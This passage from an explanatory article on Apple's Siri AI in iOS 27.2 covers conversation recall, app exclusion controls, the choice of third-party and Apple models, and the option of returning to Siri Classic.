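Apple did make saved conversations more useful in iOS 27.2 by letting Siri AI recall them in new conversations, though only in English. Until then, users had to look through them themselves. Someone who planned a trip with Siri AI last week should no longer have to find that discussion in the app before asking another question about it. The change did not add folders, but it reduces the need for them.

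The same update put the controls for excluding apps from Siri AI's results in one place. This might help with one of Viticci's smaller complaints, that reminders appeared twice because his Calendar app also showed them. Excluding Calendar should remove the duplicates, but Siri AI would then presumably leave out his meetings too, so it would be better if Siri AI detected when two entries were the same task.

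### Choosing another model

In July, the Techlicious reviewer was waiting for the promised option to use Claude for harder questions. At release, ChatGPT was still available as an extension on the Mac, according to Cunningham. Users could give ChatGPT a different voice from Siri's so they could tell which was answering. It is unclear whether Claude was also available by December.

Apple did give people some choice among its own models in Shortcuts. The contents list of Viticci's full iOS 27 review includes Cloud Pro and World Knowledge as additions to the Use Model action, so someone building an automation can choose Apple's strongest model directly. That option doesn't help someone who has just asked Siri a difficult question and received a poor answer.

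Cunningham found that Mac users had also gained the option to leave the Siri AI beta and either turn Siri off or return to the old assistant, which Apple now calls Siri Classic. Leaving the beta also returns the Spotlight search box to its earlier design. Siri Classic may be more useful for someone who mainly sets timers and has found the new version slower.
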